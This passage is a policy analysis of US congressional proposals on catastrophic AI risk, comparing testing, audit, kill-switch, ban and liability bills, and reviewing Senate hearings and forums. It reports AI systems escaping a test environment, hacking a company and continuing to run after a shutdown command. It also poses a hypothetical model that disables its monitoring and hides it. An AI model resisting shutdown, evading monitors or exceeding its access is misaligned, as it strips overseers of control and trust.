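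Under the bill, a developer may release a system as long as it takes part in the program and supplies what the department requests. The text contains no approval step or passing grade, and the department could not forbid a release because of a bad result. Critics have nonetheless treated the bill as a requirement for federal permission. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes it as "testing and approval before deployment" and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

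Ball's objection still has some force, because the bill sets no deadline for completing the testing. An energy secretary could delay a release for months by repeatedly requesting more material, and the bill itself gives the developer no way to appeal.

Under the act, Congress would have to pass a second law before the department could block a model for being dangerous. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and certification. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

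The bill went to the Commerce Committee. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

### Audits and emergency orders: the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it grew out of one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry under its full name, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring give a date a month earlier.

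The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but defines the danger much more narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and many small frauds do not count as a single incident.

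Larger developers have more obligations. Any company that has trained a frontier model must publish a report by the time the model is released, covering the model's intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. The company must also tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

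A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a federally licensed outside assessor. The assessor judges whether the plan is good enough and reports at least every six months.

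A model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard is permissive, because a model with expected benefits of $100 billion could meet it despite expected damage of $50 billion. The assessor would have to trust both estimates, though, and nobody has a reliable way to make either one.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger left too little time. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could request a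 hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Most violations would cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A company that only just qualifies as very large averages about $1.7 billion a year in revenue, so a year-long violation could cost it 22% of its annual revenue. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over the full 90 days. Willful defiance would also be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

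One weakness of the bill is that the Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that the Science Committee could also consider parts of it. Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors from both parties in November. By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite a report in Politico. Her version would override only less strict state laws, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version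 could pass the House, where Democrats will have a majority in January, but without Republican support it would fall short of 60 votes in the Senate.

### The Senate bills of 2026

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

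A similar House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model that causes catastrophic harm. The bill is by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Kennedy's bill would apparently require a company to have an off switch but not to use it.

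Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed several measures with similar names. The one aimed most directly at risk is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he introduced with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Schatz argued in an October interview that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

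Warner's SAFE AI Act is part of the broad AI framework he released in July. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models, and it would ban software designed to bypass their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. The framework also includes the AI AGENT Act, which has little to do with catastrophic risk and would give verified AI agents access to large online platforms so they could act for consumers.

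Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most far-reaching restrictions. On 3 September they announced a bill to permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in both chambers that month, would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, comparable to the penalty for illegally developing a nuclear weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

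According to the sponsors' summary, quoted by WLRN, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems powerful enough to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

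Current systems have already done some of these things. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that one OpenAI agent kept running after a shutdown command until staff intervened manually. The ban could therefore apply to products already on sale if meeting one or two criteria were enough, but it would apply only to future machines if a system had to meet all of them.

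Other Democrats also support prohibitions. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed banning both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and creating an independent AI safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who cosponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Khanna's bill would also impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring.

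### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, which closely resembles the FRONTIER Act in several respects. The government could block a model that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer periodically, and would have 72 hours to notify the department if such an event seemed about to happen.

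The bill's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion governs the power to block a model, though some coverage gave the impression that it applies to the whole bill. Developers of the most powerful models would have to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep up a security program whether or not that threshold is met, according to a company statement in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

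The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is who can stop a model in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can stop it first, and the company can go to court later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release, according to Tom's Hardware. This would protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but a dangerous model could stay in use while lawyers prepared the case.

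According to Yeni Şafak, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading AI companies had, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in the contents because it is one of the companies the law would regulate.

### Liability, duties of care and incident reports

Another group of proposals relies on lawsuits. Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Reason, it would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable when a failure to take reasonable care causes harm. In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which runs nearly 300 pages and would place a duty of care on AI developers. According to Roll Call (2026), it combines proposals from members of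 both parties on AI and on the internet generally.

Liability has an advantage over licensing and testing because Congress does not have to decide in advance which precautions are right. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has reason to work that out itself. But this incentive weakens as the potential disaster gets larger. A developer worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Liability is therefore better suited to the ordinary harms that the AI LEAD Act mostly addresses than to the catastrophes covered by the FRONTIER Act.

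Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October 2026 for addressing what she called "catastrophic" risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over an agent, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. The framework may matter more than some of the bills because Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January.

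| Proposal | Sponsors | Main remedy | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework (2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | License from an oversight body | Published as an outline |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Review by a Commerce Department office | Introduced in the Senate; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Testing by the Energy Department | Senate Commerce Committee |
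| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Durbin, Hawley | Lawsuits | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act (2026) | Blackburn | Duty of care | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Lieu, Moran of Texas | Shutdown on federal orders | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act (2026) | Kennedy | Shutdown by the developer | Senate floor, where one objection stopped it |
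| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (2026) | Warner, Schatz, Kim | Federal oversight | Introduced in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Sanders, Casar | Prohibition | Introduced in both chambers |
| Cantwell's framework (2026) | Cantwell | Incident reports | Published as an outline |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Written by Anthropic | Outside evaluation, court orders | Circulated among lawmakers |

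Kennedy's bill got furthest by this measure, but only because he tried to skip the committee stage, which does not show that it had more support than the others. None of the stages in the table involves a recorded vote, so most senators have never had to take a public position on any of these proposals.

### One test result under four bills

The practical differences between the bills are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years it has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI, so the FRONTIER Act would treat the company as very large. Before release, its safety team runs 100 trials that give the model a chance to switch off the software monitoring it. In seven, the model does so and then conceals what it did.

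Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the company would already have to be taking part in the Energy Department's program. The bill doesn't require it to volunteer the result, but it would have to hand over its records if the department requested them as part of the testing. The department would run its own tests, in which this behavior would count as "scheming", and would send the company a formal report with recommendations for containing the model. The company could then release the model anyway, and would face the fine of at least $1 million a day only if it refused to cooperate.

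Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would probably not have to file a 72-hour incident report, because the bill excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The report would be required if the model had deceived the company in the same way during ordinary work, and in a manner that materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a good reason for the exception, since companies would have an incentive to run easier tests if every alarming result triggered a federal report. But it also means that companies would not have to report the clearest early warning of a loss of control within 72 hours.

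The government would learn the result more slowly by other routes. The company must send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and must publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases the model. The licensed assessor would have access to the trial records and, if they invalidated an earlier favorable finding, would have seven days to tell the department and the company.

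The assessor would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could then suspend the model. To make that finding, the assessor would have to conclude that a model evading its controls could plausibly kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, and that the danger was present or impending. Seven failures in 100 trials would not be enough on their own. Without that finding, the assessor could only recommend fixes. The bill would require the company to describe its response to the recommendations, though regulations might also require it to make the fixes.

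Kennedy's bill, as he described it, would require the company to have a shutdown mechanism but let its managers decide whether to use it. It would not require a report. The trials are relevant to whether the mechanism would work, because a model that can disable monitoring software may also be able to disable an off switch. This problem is not only theoretical, since the OpenAI agent kept running after a shutdown command.

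The Sanders–Casar ban would have prohibited the company from training the model if the pause on advanced development was in force. If the pause had ended, the trials would be evidence on whether the model counts as superintelligence, because the ability to resist shutdown is one of the criteria. The company could not sell a model that met the definition, and the people who built it could face up to 20 years in prison. The same seven trials could therefore lead to a government report and a lawful release, to an outside assessment that the company must publish in redacted form, to no official response, or to a criminal case.

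### Disagreement over the remedy as a cause

A common explanation for the Senate's inaction is that its members agree on the danger but not on what to do about it. The four outcomes give this some support. Testing, auditing and prohibition differ in kind, not just in strictness. A senator who thinks the risk is small has no reason to accept a ban, while a formal report from the Energy Department wouldn't satisfy one who thinks superintelligence would end human life.

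The proposals differ most on who could stop a model. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the developer, the FRONTIER Act to the commerce secretary, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security, and Anthropic's draft to a judge. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both acts, it would have to state how the homeland security secretary's orders fit with that rule.

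The survey *What Washington Says About AGI* found three senators plainly worried about safety, and they chose different remedies. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a testing bill, while Sanders proposed a ban.

Most of the other differences look negotiable. The Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act use the same computing threshold, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. One law could include government tests, outside audits, incident reports and a right to sue. Hawley has sponsored licensing, testing and liability at various times, so he at least doesn't consider them incompatible. In September 2026, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed combining a duty of care with government auditors and a possible role for the courts, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026),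 a reprint of a Reuters report.

Senators also probably did not agree on the danger, at least before 2026. The Center for AI Safety noted that Cruz came out against AI regulation in 2023. Only three senators in the survey were plainly worried, though others may have had concerns they did not express. Paul's alternative to Kennedy's bill was a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. His disagreement was about whether Congress knows enough to act, so a better-drafted shutdown requirement might not have changed his mind.

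The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act almost ten months before the FRONTIER Act and nearly a year before the bills from Kennedy and Sanders. During those months the committee could have taken up the bill and let members amend it without having to choose among half a dozen rivals. Cruz may have expected no version to win a majority, in which case disagreement over the remedy kept the bill off the schedule. But he may also have opposed federal testing or had other priorities, and the bill's lack of progress is consistent with all of these.

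When Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, was asked in September 2026 about the prospects for AI legislation, he listed other things Congress had not finished, including a budget, and said, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). The crowded calendar he described would delay even a bill whose contents everyone accepted.

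Disagreement over the remedy best explains the autumn of 2026, when the Republican leader and a Democrat were still negotiating over standards of care, auditors and judges. It also fits the success of the two defense-act provisions, which left the choice of remedy open. It explains much less about 2023 to 2025, when few senators had backed any remedy. Nor does it do much to explain why no committee held a markup where members could have chosen among the competing proposals.

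## What senators have been told about the risk, and the arguments against legislating

Senators may also have left the safety bills alone because the executives and scientists advising them gave them reasons to wait. From 2023 on, senators questioned these advisers about AI in public hearings and private meetings. Some thought AI could end human life, others put the chance at zero, and many wanted the Senate to deal with other problems first.

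### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" during the 118th Congress.

| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence (May 2023) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| Principles for Regulation (July 2023) | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
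| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia) |
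| Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown, formerly on OpenAI's board), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the May hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. He listed several dangers and said "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was that AI would put millions of people out of work. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said he didn't think anyone in the room knew.

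Altman told Blumenthal that his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world", according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. He proposed a new agency to license the development of large models, along with independent audits and tests. IBM's Montgomery asked for narrower rules in prepared remarks reported by Fortune (2023). She called for "precision regulation", by which IBM means regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

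According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency at that hearing. Durbin chaired the full Judiciary Committee and Graham was its senior Republican, so the idea had support from the committee's leaders in both parties. But supporting an idea at a hearing doesn't commit a senator to act on it, and no bill to create such an agency got a committee vote.

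The July hearing dealt with catastrophe much more directly, though the Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists only five senators as present. Many members were flying back to Washington that day, so the low turnout may have had nothing to do with the subject. Blumenthal told the three witnesses that their written testimony described dangers as grave as human extinction. He noted that several of them expected some of the worst biological dangers within about two years. He called for a regulator that would also invest in countermeasures, such as those against an AI system that resists being turned off.

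Amodei sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already present, models that help people misuse science would come next, and fully autonomous models that threaten humanity would come last. He focused on the second group because it was close and severe. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a bioweapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic was concerned that AI would let many more people complete those steps.

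The senators also had other concerns. Hawley named his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and said his "true nightmare" was one, two or three corporations controlling AI. He asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Amy Klobuchar was most interested in fake election ads. She also warned that without quick action Congress "could decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

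Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". He and Hawley published their licensing framework later that year and introduced their testing bill in 2025. Meanwhile, their subcommittee moved on to journalism and election deepfakes.

### An analysis of the testimony

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings (15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses) to look for beliefs about AI that the participants shared. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

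She found that participants assumed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing American values by building it. Even Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, valued the potential benefits at $14 quadrillion or more. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

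Leach argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the industry, but the timing of her examples doesn't always support this. She quotes Nvidia's Dally saying that the AI genie is already out of the bottle, and then Booker using the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third.

Her description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry is also too strong. The paper's text counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but its appendix lists all 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them as purely from the technology industry. Adding Marcus and Bengio, whom Leach classifies as both academic and industry, makes ten. Adding Toner, Mitchell and Saunders, who had left the companies they came to talk about, makes 13. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on who is included.

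Leach also doesn't mention a second coder checking her themes or report how many passages fell under each. She was looking for framings that the industry dominated, which made her more likely to find them. None of her themes covers catastrophe, so the analysis can't show how often witnesses raised it.

She concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider using regulation to slow AI down. But Altman had asked for licenses, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for high-risk development at the same hearing where he dismissed a pause. Licensing would slow a company down while it waited for approval. The hearings better support the narrower claim that senators thought a general halt was impossible and looked for remedies that would let the race continue.

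### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer thought committee hearings were too slow for AI. He worked with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich to arrange three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, and then nine private "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. More than 150 experts took part. The first forum brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman together with union and civil rights leaders. Later ones covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy, copyright, long-term risk and national security.

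The forum on long-term risk met on 6 December 2023. Its 17 participants included Bengio, Russell, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado. Schumer said the goal was to consider "what guardrails, if any," the country needed (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He said most applications of AI were less inherently dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering.

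No transcript exists, but Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together the discussion from participants' accounts. Schumer gave each participant 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", slang for the probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control over AI, put the chance of disaster in the double digits. Russell objected that the outcome depends on what people decide, so it shouldn't be forecast like the weather.

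Several participants answered zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. His account may well be accurate, but nobody outside the room can check it. People who have built their careers on the danger also stand to lose if it turns out to be small.

Apart from the four hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any part of the forum on long-term risk, though staff crowded the room. The national security forum that afternoon drew five. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in his remarks there, which were about 450 words long.

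In the *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer told the participants they could all agree that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom, including for long-term risks. He also saw a federal role in research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Five months later, the four senators' official summary of the same meeting was more cautious. It doesn't mention enforcement, and it describes participants as having "varied substantially in their level of concern" and mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration.

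### The roadmap and its $32 billion

That summary appeared in the roadmap that the four senators published on 15 May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The 31-page document proposes no bill on catastrophic risk. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". They asked committees to consider a "risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, and to work out what would justify requiring tests before release. They also wanted a framework for deciding when an AI system is dangerous enough in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear secrets.

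The only recommendation on AGI is in the chapter on national security. The senators noted that AGI involved great uncertainty and had no agreed definition. They asked "the relevant committees" to work with experts to define it better, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy based on that analysis. This was a sensible order of work, but the senators set no deadline and named no committee. Experts hadn't managed the first task either, so a committee could follow the advice and never reach the policy.

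The roadmap's best-known number is its spending target. The senators asked for "at least $32 billion per year" for AI outside defense, as soon as possible. Roll Call (2024) correctly reported $32 billion a year, while Fortune (2024) reported $32 billion or more over three years and The Hill reported $32 billion by 2026.

They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had led. The commission's schedule was $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each year after that. The first three years total $56 billion, so the three-year version of the target is too low. The Hill's version is correct if it means that annual spending reaches $32 billion in 2026. Most of the money would have gone to research and infrastructure, though the priorities included testing facilities and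 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that studied the risks of advanced models.

Many of the forums' participants were disappointed. Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, pointed out that the group had formed because AI did not fit any one committee's jurisdiction, and had then handed regulation back to the committees. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Thirteen organizations published a "shadow report" in reply. One contributor's list of the gaps the report filled, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, covered competition, privacy, enforcement and government expertise, but not catastrophic risk. Even the roadmap's critics therefore put little pressure on senators to address that risk.

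### Whether secrecy was to blame

The dispute over the forums revived in late 2026, when Senate Democrats were choosing their next leader. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that the secrecy had helped kill AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public could understand the proposals, or the need for them, when the discussion took place behind closed doors. The center had urged Schumer in 2023 to hold public hearings. Hickok and Rotenberg reported that Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from negotiations on bipartisan bills.

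Because the forums were private, no outsider could challenge the reasons of people with large financial interests who told senators the risk was zero. But the forums didn't replace public hearings. Russell and Bengio had described the danger under oath at an open hearing in July, five months before they described it to Schumer in private. If publicity were enough to produce a law, that hearing should have led to more than it did. The working group also published the participants' written statements, so a determined reporter could have found most of the arguments.

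Schumer's explanation accounts for some of the failures. Democrats had 51 seats in 2023–24 and needed Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Republicans controlled the House. But Democrats didn't need Republican votes to get a bill through a committee. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on deceptive AI in elections. Other committees could have approved a bill on catastrophic risk, but until December 2024 senators had offered them little more than outlines. The forums may have contributed to the shortage of bills, since a senator who expected Schumer's group to produce a plan had reason to wait for it.

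### Uncertain evidence

At the forum on long-term risk, the most careful case for waiting came from Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) compared fears about AGI with fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people worried that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and serious physicists published papers on such questions. No such black hole appeared, and Omaar thought it would have been wrong to halt the research because of a speculative disaster.

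Experts disagreed about AGI, legislators couldn't tell which of them were right, and it wasn't clear which disaster scenarios the experts found most plausible. A legislator in that position can do damage, because a rule aimed at the wrong threat costs money and gives people a false sense of safety. Omaar still didn't conclude that senators should ignore AGI. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, test for signs of it, and prepare a plan in case it arrived.

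A weakness of the comparison with the collider is that physicists had good evidence of safety before they switched the machine on, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence for machines more capable than people. Bourgon told the same forum that general AI systems would differ from earlier technologies, so the methods of the past 50 years would be inadequate. Russell answered that people may be skeptical of the risk if they already know how to control such systems, and no one in the room had claimed to know how.

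Uncertainty about the danger also matters less than it seems to. Suppose a law costs companies $2 billion a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The law pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Senators who don't know whether the total risk is 1% or 20% can still have good reason to pass it. But they need to be confident that the law would lower the risk by that much, and in 2023 nobody could give them that confidence.

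Uncertainty is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban, which would do great harm if the fears are mistaken, but a much weaker one against compulsory testing, which would produce the missing evidence. Omaar's institute would have relied on whistleblowers and on companies volunteering their results, but a company with alarming results has the least reason to volunteer them.

### A young technology and a race with China

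When the roadmap came out, Schumer gave the New York Times a different reason for the lack of rules: "It's very hard to do regulations because AI is changing too quickly" (quoted by Lazzaro). Congress can take years to amend a statute, while developers may change how they build models within months. Early rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, but half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. Altman favored licensing but told senators that a new law should not stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating.

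Waiting to legislate can also make later change harder. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, before they have invested in it and grown used to it. Blumenthal made the same point about social media, which Congress left alone until its business model was too entrenched to change easily. A bill can avoid imposing costs on small companies simply by exempting them, as the FRONTIER Act does for its most expensive duties. Another difficulty with Schumer's position, which Lazzaro noticed, is that the senators who didn't want to rush regulation wanted $32 billion a year "as soon as possible".

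IBM proposed regulating the uses of AI, which change more slowly than models do. This works well for hiring or lending, where an identifiable business applies the system to identifiable people, but badly for catastrophic risk. A terrorist using stolen weights would hide from regulators, and a model that escapes control during testing has no approved use to regulate.

Senators worried most openly about China. Opening the forum on long-term risk, Schumer asked whether other countries would follow if the United States limited AGI. If they didn't, a dangerous system might still be built, only later and in a country where American law didn't apply. The United States would have given up its lead and its influence over how the technology is used, and gained very little safety. Dally told senators they had to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead".

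How persuasive this argument is depends on how much a rule slows American companies down. A ban on superintelligence would let anyone who ignored it win the race, unless other countries agreed to one too. Publishing a safety plan or reporting a theft within 72 hours would take a company very little time. Requiring developers to secure their model weights would help protect the American lead, because it would make the weights harder for China to steal.

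The claim that China will win because it has no rules also seemed to conflict with other testimony. Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia, urged senators not to copy China's regulations, which he considered too heavily directed by the state. Both warnings could be right, since China's rules may serve the Communist Party's control over speech and do little to prevent catastrophe, but senators would have to look at what the rules cover before drawing either lesson.

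Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's position, because its witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that regulation might stall it. This contradiction is easier to resolve, since AI could be inevitable worldwide while America's lead in it remains fragile.

### Present harms and the philosophical case

Some people object only to laws about catastrophe, because they want Congress to act on the harm AI already causes. Several participants made this case at the forum on long-term risk. Okezue Bell, the president of the technology advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them. The objection has force because preventing catastrophe and addressing current harm compete for the same hearings and floor time. Talk of superhuman AI also benefits AI companies, because it makes their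 products sound powerful and draws attention away from people who have a claim against them today.

In the Senate, though, attention to present harms mostly displaced attention to future ones. One of the nine forums was about long-term risk, while much of the rest covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Only one of the first five Judiciary hearings centered on catastrophe. Congress later passed a law against intimate deepfakes but no binding law on frontier models. Bills on political deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data also failed, so advocates for other causes can fairly say that they didn't win either. The two camps probably had more to gain from cooperating than either admitted, because testing, audits and incident reports would help with both kinds of harm.

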